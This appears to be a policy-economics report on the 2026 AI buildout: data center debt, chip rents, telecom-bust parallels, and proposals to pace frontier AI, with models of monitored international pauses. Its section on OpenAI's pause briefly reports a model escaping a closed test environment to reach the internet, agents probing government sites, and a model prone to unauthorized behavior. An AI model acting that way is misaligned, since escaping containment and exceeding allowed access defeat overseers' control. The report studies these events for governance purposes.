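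*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, which fund the next wave of data centers, want 15% to 16%. So lenders still expect existing tenants to pay their rent but doubt that the next sites will do as well. This is some of the best evidence for overshoot, because it concerns data centers that are still planned.

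Some risk remains even when a data center has a signed tenant. According to Schmedders, a venture borrowed about $27 billion, around 90% of the project's value, for Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana. The venture has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 it owes. Meta can leave every four years, when its leases come up for renewal, but it must then make up the difference if the site sells for less than an agreed floor. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it.

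Cancelled projects are weaker evidence. Parekh relays a Financial Times report that at least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked by opponents in 2026. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) describes the same 47 as having "fallen through", which is an overstatement because a delayed project may still open. MacCarthy cites a separate estimate of $260 billion in cancellations.

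More than 1,000 US communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and utility regulators refused to connect some projects that didn't bring their own power. Cancellations for these reasons make a later glut less likely. Bernstein, a research firm, estimates that only about 35% of the planned US pipeline is credible. If Bernstein is right, predictions of a glut based on announced plans count nearly three times as much capacity as they should.

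A project that fails for lack of money or tenants is more worrying. The best-known candidate is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that the developers had arranged financing to add nearly a gigawatt to the planned 1.2 gigawatts, but operational and financial problems ended the expansion. The original site still serves OpenAI, but may not have full power until mid-2027, more than a year late. The failed expansion is consistent with either side's argument, because the partners could have wanted less compute or been unable to deliver it on time.

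Some of the largest builders are also spending more cash than they bring in. *Five Tech Giants Report, Three With Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), reports free cash flow (the cash left after investment) for the third quarter. It was negative $33.5 billion at Amazon, negative $9.1 billion at Alphabet and negative $2.1 billion at Meta, but positive $18.6 billion at Microsoft. S&P expects six of the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029.

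*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for the quarter. Cash from their own businesses covered roughly seven-eighths of that, leaving a shortfall of about $26 billion, part of which came from a $5.2 billion European fine on Alphabet. These figures are approximate because the companies define the terms differently. The four companies could slow their spending without going bankrupt, but some of the builders that rent to them could not.

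Debt will probably matter more in 2027. Mills writes that a third of AI capital spending already comes from debt, but that figure is based on a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the capital spending of the five largest builders to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

### Signs of shortage

Chip rents are the clearest evidence against a glut today. TMTPost's *B200 Spot Rents Rise 28% in Six Months* (2026) gives figures from the data company Silicon Data for the B200, a recent Nvidia chip. Between May and November, its spot rent rose 28%, while rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that renters expect the shortage to ease, but renters who expected a severe glut within a year would be unlikely to pay 14% more for a two-year contract.

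Chip rents could fall a long way before new data centers became unprofitable. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion and holds about 84,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for a B300, the same type of chip, at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, renting out every chip all year would bring in about $8 billion, almost the full cost of the campus.

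Suppose the owner of a new campus rents out 80% of chip-hours and pays $300 million a year in running costs, the chips last five years and the buildings 20, and investors require a 10% return. The campus then breaks even at a rent of about $3.50 an hour, or about $4.80 if the chips last only three years. The spot rent is two to three times the break-even rent in either case.

Most owners probably earn less than the spot rent, because they signed long contracts when prices were lower. The calculation is strong evidence of a shortage in 2026, but it is also a reason to expect overshoot later, because rents this far above cost would attract too many builders.

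Older chips are still earning money. Rents for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, rose in late November, although B200 rents rose much faster over six months than those of older chips. Owners who assumed a chip would be nearly worthless after three or four years have been too pessimistic so far. But customers rent old chips partly because they can't get enough new ones, so old chips would probably lose the most in a glut.

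Cloud companies say that they can sell whatever they build. Amazon's chief executive said that its capacity for 2027 was "largely" sold out and that customers had already bought much of its capacity for 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. His statement excludes EC2, Amazon's general service for renting servers. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that tenants are taking new space as soon as builders finish it and that vacancies are shrinking worldwide. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but it did so because other companies delivered capacity late.

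Cloud revenue is rising quickly too. In the third quarter, it grew 39% from a year earlier at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Based on Yicai's figures, the three companies' combined cloud revenue grew about 56%, to roughly $110 billion.

Capital spending at the same three companies and Meta grew 84%. Much of that money pays for capacity that isn't running yet, so the fact that spending is growing faster than sales doesn't show that anyone has overbuilt. But sales growth will have to speed up, or spending growth slow down, for the two to stay in balance. Some of Google's sales growth came from selling its own chips to customers, which is weak evidence of how full its data centers are.

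The industry has no good public measure of utilization. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) argues that most of Nvidia's growth comes from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. It cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity center on AI chips. The other 10 aren't necessarily idle, since Microsoft also runs a large ordinary cloud business.

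Zitron's point about chips in storage deserves more attention. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has acknowledged having chips in inventory that the company couldn't plug in. Those chips are idle because they lack electricity, so they aren't a sign of weak demand. But capacity could jump when new sites get power, and some chips will have lost part of their value before they are used.

The first possible sign of slack came in late November. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic handed chips back to SpaceX, and that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, by 29%, from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The new price is still above EconoTimes' market figures of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, so SpaceX looks more like an expensive supplier moving toward the market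 price than one hurt by a glut. A 29% fall in market rents would be much stronger evidence of a glut.

### The telecom build-out

Between 1996 and 2001, American companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fiber to carry internet traffic. Many of them relied on the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown about that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that by 1997 it was only doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic about 25,000 times, compared with 16 times for annual doubling.

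According to estimates from 2001 and 2002, less than 5% of long-distance fiber was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trenches was the main expense and extra strands added little. But engineers had learned to send many more signals down each strand, so the fiber in use could carry far more traffic than its builders had planned.

William Norton recorded a fall in the US wholesale price of internet traffic from about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000 to $120 in 2003. Telecom investment roughly halved over the same years, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Traffic kept growing, and within a decade the surplus fiber was helping to carry streaming video.

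AI builders could repeat the forecasting mistake. MacCarthy notes that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Another 330-fold rise by 2028 is unlikely. Tokens are also a poor measure of what customers will pay for, since a model that reasons at length can use thousands of them on one question. Mills reports that companies are already switching to open-weight models that need less computing, which lets the same capacity serve more customers, as better signaling did on fiber.

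The AI boom is also larger than the telecom boom was. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) expect capital spending by five technology companies to reach 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, while telecom investment peaked at about 1.5%. The 2.4% figure somewhat overstates investment in the US because it includes spending abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US buildout alone to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

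But most of the fiber was unused when companies finished laying it, whereas customers are using AI data centers as soon as they open. The largest AI builders also have very profitable older businesses, which most of the new telecom companies lacked. These differences make an early collapse less likely, though they don't rule out a later one, particularly among builders that depend on debt.

Surplus AI compute would also lose value much faster than surplus fiber. Fiber from 1999 can still carry traffic, but a chip from 2026 may barely be worth the electricity to run it by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of a data center campus's cost, and real estate and power infrastructure the other third. If demand took five years to catch up with an AI glut, mostly the real estate and power infrastructure would still be useful.

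Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that investors lost money in the railroad, electricity and telecom busts, but society kept lasting benefits. He doubts that an AI bust would leave similar benefits. He may be too pessimistic about the power connections, which are the hardest part of a data center to get. Cheap chips would also help society, but only for a few years.

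### Rivalry, demand or scaling returns

The rise in spending could be explained without rivalry. Wachter and Wachter report that the five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, and expect them to invest $755 billion in 2026 and about $1.09 trillion in 2027. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and calculate that AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. In their basic model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so it wants 2.7 times as much capital and invests heavily to reach that level.

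The BIS working paper *The AI investment race* bases its estimate on rivalry instead. It puts investment at 1.5 times the socially efficient level, rising to about 3 times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers. A third of the spending would be excess in the first case, and two-thirds in the second.

Both studies are consistent with the investment boom, but each assumes a motive for the spending instead of testing for it. If the BIS model is right, some of the money buys a better position against rivals, so Wachter and Wachter infer too large a jump in productivity. Returns to scale could also drive spending, since a lab with no rivals might still buy more compute every year if larger training runs reliably produced more valuable models.

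Chip rental prices can't show whether labs are renting chips to beat rivals or to serve customers, because both raise prices equally. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all raised their 2026 spending forecasts between January and July, but they may have been responding to the same demand rather than to each other. DeepSeek's release doesn't distinguish the two motives any more clearly.

Better data would start by dividing each lab's compute between serving customers and developing models. The part that serves customers mostly reflects demand. For the rest, a researcher could estimate something like

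new orders = k·R + d·D + s·S

where R is unexpected news about a rival's capacity, D is the lab's own customer backlog and S is how much its last increase in training compute improved its models. The coefficient k would measure rivalry, d demand and s the returns to scale. The estimate would need the dates of orders, which companies rarely publish, and enough surprises to tell the three effects apart.

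Local construction bans might provide those surprises. MacCarthy writes that Texas and New York have halted new AI data centers. Suppose a ban delays one company's site for reasons unrelated to AI demand. A rival that wants to stay ahead in model quality can then order a little less compute. A rival that sells cloud computing should order more, because some of the delayed company's customers will need another supplier. The two motives therefore imply opposite responses, although a company with both, like Google, might not change its orders at all.

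A cruder comparison is between Meta and companies that sell compute, since Meta earns its return on AI mainly through better advertising. Wachter and Wachter base much of their 2027 forecast for Amazon and Alphabet on contracts with outside customers, but their forecast for Meta relies on its stated intention to keep investing alongside its Superintelligence Labs. Meta accounts for about 18% of the forecast total. That share does not measure how much of the investment comes from rivalry rather than demand, because better advertising is a real return and some of Amazon's and Alphabet's contracts are with AI labs that are racing each other.

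Cloud companies are probably building so much mainly because of demand, since customers take the capacity immediately and pay high prices for it. Rivalry probably matters more for the labs' long commitments, which they make before anyone knows who will use the capacity. Neither judgment is enough to estimate k.

### One correction or a repeating cycle

Spending can fall sharply even if nobody has overbuilt. Take a company with 100 units of capacity, a quarter of which it replaces each year. If AI becomes 2.7 times as productive and the company now wants 270 units, it has to buy 195 to reach them within a year. After that it needs only about 68 a year to replace what wears out. Its purchases fall by two-thirds, and its suppliers suffer, although it has exactly the capacity it wants. (The 25% replacement rate is illustrative.)

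Falling capital spending or share prices would therefore not be enough to establish overshoot. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, while chip rents were rising. Investors may have realized that orders can't keep growing at this rate. Overshoot would show up as unused capacity and falling rents. An oscillation would also require a second shortage after builders had cut back too far.

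Wachter and Wachter's totals were flat in 2022 and 2023 and have risen every year since. They show only one upswing so far, which is not evidence of a cycle. The telecom boom was a single overshoot, and the surplus fiber lasted so long that companies did not need another building boom soon afterward.

An AI compute surplus is more likely to turn into a shortage because chips wear out or become obsolete sooner. In the earlier example, builders ended up with 225 units when customers wanted 169, a surplus equal to a quarter of capacity. Suppose they then stop buying, a fifth of the chips retire over the next year, and demand grows another 30%. Capacity falls to 180 while demand rises to 220, leaving a shortage. Memory chip makers have gone through repeated gluts and shortages for decades.

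A second shortage might be milder than the first, because the buildings and power connections would already exist and owners could refill them with chips within months. Lenders may also limit the first overshoot. In the equations with late restraint, a lab's capacity starts to restrain it only once that capacity is running, but lenders began charging CoreWeave more while its chips were still scarce. This early restraint is weakest for companies that can pay for most of their construction themselves.

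A single overshoot, mostly among builders that rely on debt, therefore seems more likely than a regular cycle. Such an overshoot wouldn't necessarily slow the race in AI capability. According to the BIS paper, larger booms are likely to end in deeper busts, with owners selling specialized hardware at fire-sale prices. Labs that still had money could then train larger models for less than they pay today.

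## Changing the delays: disclosure, waiting periods and monitored pauses

Most proposals for slowing the AI race would change its delays directly. Some would give rivals news sooner, and others would make each lab wait before releasing or using a new model.

| Proposal | Delay it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Labs publish what their internal models can do | Observation lag | Shorter |
| Outside evaluators work inside labs | Observation lag | Shorter, if they publish quickly |
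| Government vets models before release | Internal-public gap | Wider, which lengthens the observation lag unless officials share results |
| Labs wait before a new model helps build the next | Release interval | Longer |
| Countries pause under inspection | Observation lag | Shorter while the pause lasts |

None of these changes the commitment lag, so they would do more about capability racing than about surplus data centers.

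### Evaluators inside labs

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this has begun, and that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

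Rivals would otherwise have had to guess this from Anthropic's later releases. News like this may lead them to build faster, but an evaluator with employee-like access could also confirm that a lab has slowed down. An evaluator who reports only to the lab or to a government doesn't shorten any rival's observation lag.

Faster news probably brings only a modest benefit. In the earlier yearly example, which used illustrative values, removing a 2.5-month lag lowered the minimum hazard for pacing from about 11% to 10% a year. Faster news can also backfire at some levels of trust.

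Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. None of these headings covers how much compute is on order, which is the information that would do most to prevent investment overshoot.

### Vetting before release

In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry. Siegler wrote that month that both were still in the works. The White House plan doesn't seem to have become law. At the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress to require testing, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that states had led AI regulation so far. It is unclear whether officials have vetted any model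 under the plan.

If vetting took three months, officials would learn about a new model sooner than they do now, but rivals would learn about it up to three months later. In the yearly example, lengthening the lag from 2.5 to 5.5 months raises the minimum hazard for pacing from about 11% to 12%. The lab could also use the unreleased model to develop its successor during those months.

Officials could avoid most of the extra lag by publishing early test results, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. But early results also show competitors what is possible.

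*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, prefers product liability to an approval regime. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability wouldn't delay a release, but it would make a lab pay for harm afterward, possibly years later. In the delayed equations, late restraint of this kind caused the total to overshoot, although a lab that expects lawsuits may be careful from the start.

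### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. If so, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

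In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. If each day of waiting delayed superintelligence by 2.1 days, as in the 60-day case, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

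A simple equation shows why waiting slows progress without stopping it. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use. Let s be the growth rate of capability without a wait, w the length of the wait in years and λ the growth rate with it. The model that researchers may use is weaker than the newest by a factor of e^(−λw), so:

λ = s·e^(−λw)

If capability would double every four months without a wait (an illustrative value), s is 2.08 per year. Doubling then takes 4.3 months with a 14-day wait, 5.2 with a 60-day wait and 5.7 with a 90-day wait. The wait can't make capability swing up and down, because nothing in this loop pushes capability back.

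A lab that falls behind a rival does try to catch up, and an extra delay can then cause overshoot. When every term was delayed, the lead between two equal labs overshot once the response rate (a + k) times the delay exceeded 0.37, and its swings grew once that product exceeded 1.57. A waiting period lengthens the delay but also lowers the response rate, because a lab that has to work with an older model catches up more slowly, so the product can rise or fall.

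Suppose a 60-day wait lowers the response rate by 23%, as much as it slowed research in the last example. With the illustrative a + k of 0.9 per year, the product of response rate and delay falls from 0.90 to 0.81 if the existing delay is a year, but rises from 0.19 to 0.26 if it is two and a half months. The slower response and the longer delay cancel out when the existing delay is about six and a half months. Neither change crosses a threshold, so a wait of this length probably wouldn't set off leapfrogging, and the case for it depends mainly on how much time it provides.

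What rivals learn during a waiting period depends on the rule's design. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using that version for anything except safety testing. If the auditor published the date of each filing, rivals would know that a new model existed before its developer could use it to speed up research.

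annawang would let training continue during the wait. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also accumulate new methods that they could apply all at once when training resumed.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic announced the delay on November 30, within weeks of the original start date, so rivals learned of it quickly. But Anthropic will resume when satisfied with its own safety and security work, whatever its rivals do, so the delay gives them no direct reason to slow down.

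### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios story, reports that leaders of the other companies called for limits on the same day.

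Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, accusing established companies of wanting rules that protect them from competition. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he also thinks that fears about AI are turning into a panic and that developers are responsible for making their products safe.

Amodei (2026) had anticipated the charge in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, replying that Anthropic has always argued for well-considered regulation, despite such accusations, and has tried to put caution ahead of speed. This defends Anthropic's motives, but a sincere company can still propose a rule that shuts out its competitors.

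Audits and embedded evaluators might favor the leading companies, because their cost burdens a startup more than a company worth a trillion dollars. This objection applies less to the waiting period. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does, the leaders have to wait while companies behind them catch up.

Siegler mentions other self-interested reasons for a slowdown. Labs may want to control their spending before they go public, or they may have run out of compute. Rivals gain time either way, though a slowdown caused by a compute shortage would end when new chips arrived.

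### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI stopped training these models, evaluating them and running them with tools after a model escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet.

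Other work continued, and OpenAI announced a cheaper, more powerful model on September 22. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The same day, it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorized behavior.

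Rivals learned of the pause within about a week, because The Verge had reported it by September 27. It took them longer to learn that it had ended. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The pause had ended 22 days earlier, on October 1, although some of the work may have restarted after that date.

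A rival that stopped on September 27 and waited for news of a restart would have stayed stopped for 26 days, more than twice as long as OpenAI did. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so a rival had no date to plan around. Anthropic announced a new model on September 22, but it had probably been preparing the release for some time. The episode therefore doesn't show how a rival would respond to a longer pause.

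KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, so the first pause can't have held up that release for long.

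OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. It also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. Long reviews could widen the gap between its internal and public models.

### Why a monitored pause gets harder to keep

New chips presumably kept arriving during OpenAI's eleven-day pause. If compute doubles every six months, it would grow only about 4% in that time. Over a two-year pause it would grow sixteenfold, and a country that secretly resumed racing could then catch up much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, works out how this affects a pause between two countries.

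One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap, and at first it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. With research speeds held constant, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

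(1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the factor is 2, and a six-month lead takes twelve months to close.

If both countries pause, their capabilities stay fixed, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that secretly restarts late in the pause therefore has far more research capacity than one that restarts on the first day. The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, which is zero in the main example.

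Each country decides whether the agreement is worth keeping. In the example, a pause that both respect is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country cheats and the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race.

Monitors find a secret restart at an average rate of m per month, so they miss it throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−m·w). Cheating doesn't pay if

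1.0 + 2.2·e^(−m·w) ≤ 2.5

so m·w must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27·m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. That limits m to 0.0556 per month. The two conditions are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating | Below the 1.5 gain? |
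|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

In this game, the monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable catches only 32% of secret restarts in time. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost far more than either country would pay.

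### How long the agreement could last

How long both countries would keep paying for the agreement depends heavily on its terms and on how similar the countries are.

| Change to the main example | Last month of support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
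| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supported |

With half-price monitoring, the agreement still holds at month 31.8, because by then a cheating follower no longer has time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends.

Verified safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a completed 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk gives 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation to 2.6. The countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

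A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If China's chip supply grew relative to America's, a pause would therefore be harder to monitor, even if Chinese models stayed just as far behind.

The paper assumes that compute keeps growing throughout the pause, but an agreement could also stop new orders, so that compute would grow only until existing orders were completed. Solving the follower's equation with Gan's illustrative values, and assuming that neither country builds in secret, gives a catch-up time of about 10.4 months if growth stops after one year and 6.6 months if it stops after two. The catch-up time would stay at or above 6.89 months if growth stopped within about 23 months. New sites often take at least three years, so to stop growth that soon, countries would probably also have to cancel some projects, where contracts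 allow it.

These dates follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The six-month lead, the twelve-month catch-up time and a 75% risk of catastrophe from unrestrained development come from scenarios by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the rate of compute growth, the values that countries place on survival and control, the game's risks, the cost of monitoring and the leader's 12-month response window. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, support can end at month 12.4.

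The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, but support for the agreement ends at month 10.4.

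The example also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that waits until month 36 still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. So the response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to gain a lasting military advantage.

The dates are still a useful check on ambitious plans. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers. Five years is more than three times the longest pause the main example supports, so this plan would probably need cheaper monitoring, limits on compute growth or both.

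### When one country slows alone

Gan tests a rule that closely resembles Amodei's waiting period and makes the leading country's researchers use AI models from a fixed number of months earlier. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68% if no other country is racing, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87% if the follower keeps racing. Another rule, which slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, raises the global risk to 97%.

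Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries are developing very dangerous systems at once. Under the delayed-model rule, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 36 percentage points.

The increase depends on assuming that the first country to reach the most advanced level ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening, so slowing the leader prolongs that danger. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the delayed-model rule lowers the global risk from 99% to 97%.

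Under the first assumption, the leader can also reduce risk by slowing down alone. If it pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute to safety work, the global risk falls from 80% to 29%. This works because the pause comes early, when models are less dangerous, and the safety knowledge protects every later model. The leader can't pause for longer without losing its lead.

The leader can gain more time by making its methods harder to copy. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to secure its model weights. If that makes the weights harder to steal, foreign rivals may gain less from the six-week delay than they otherwise would.
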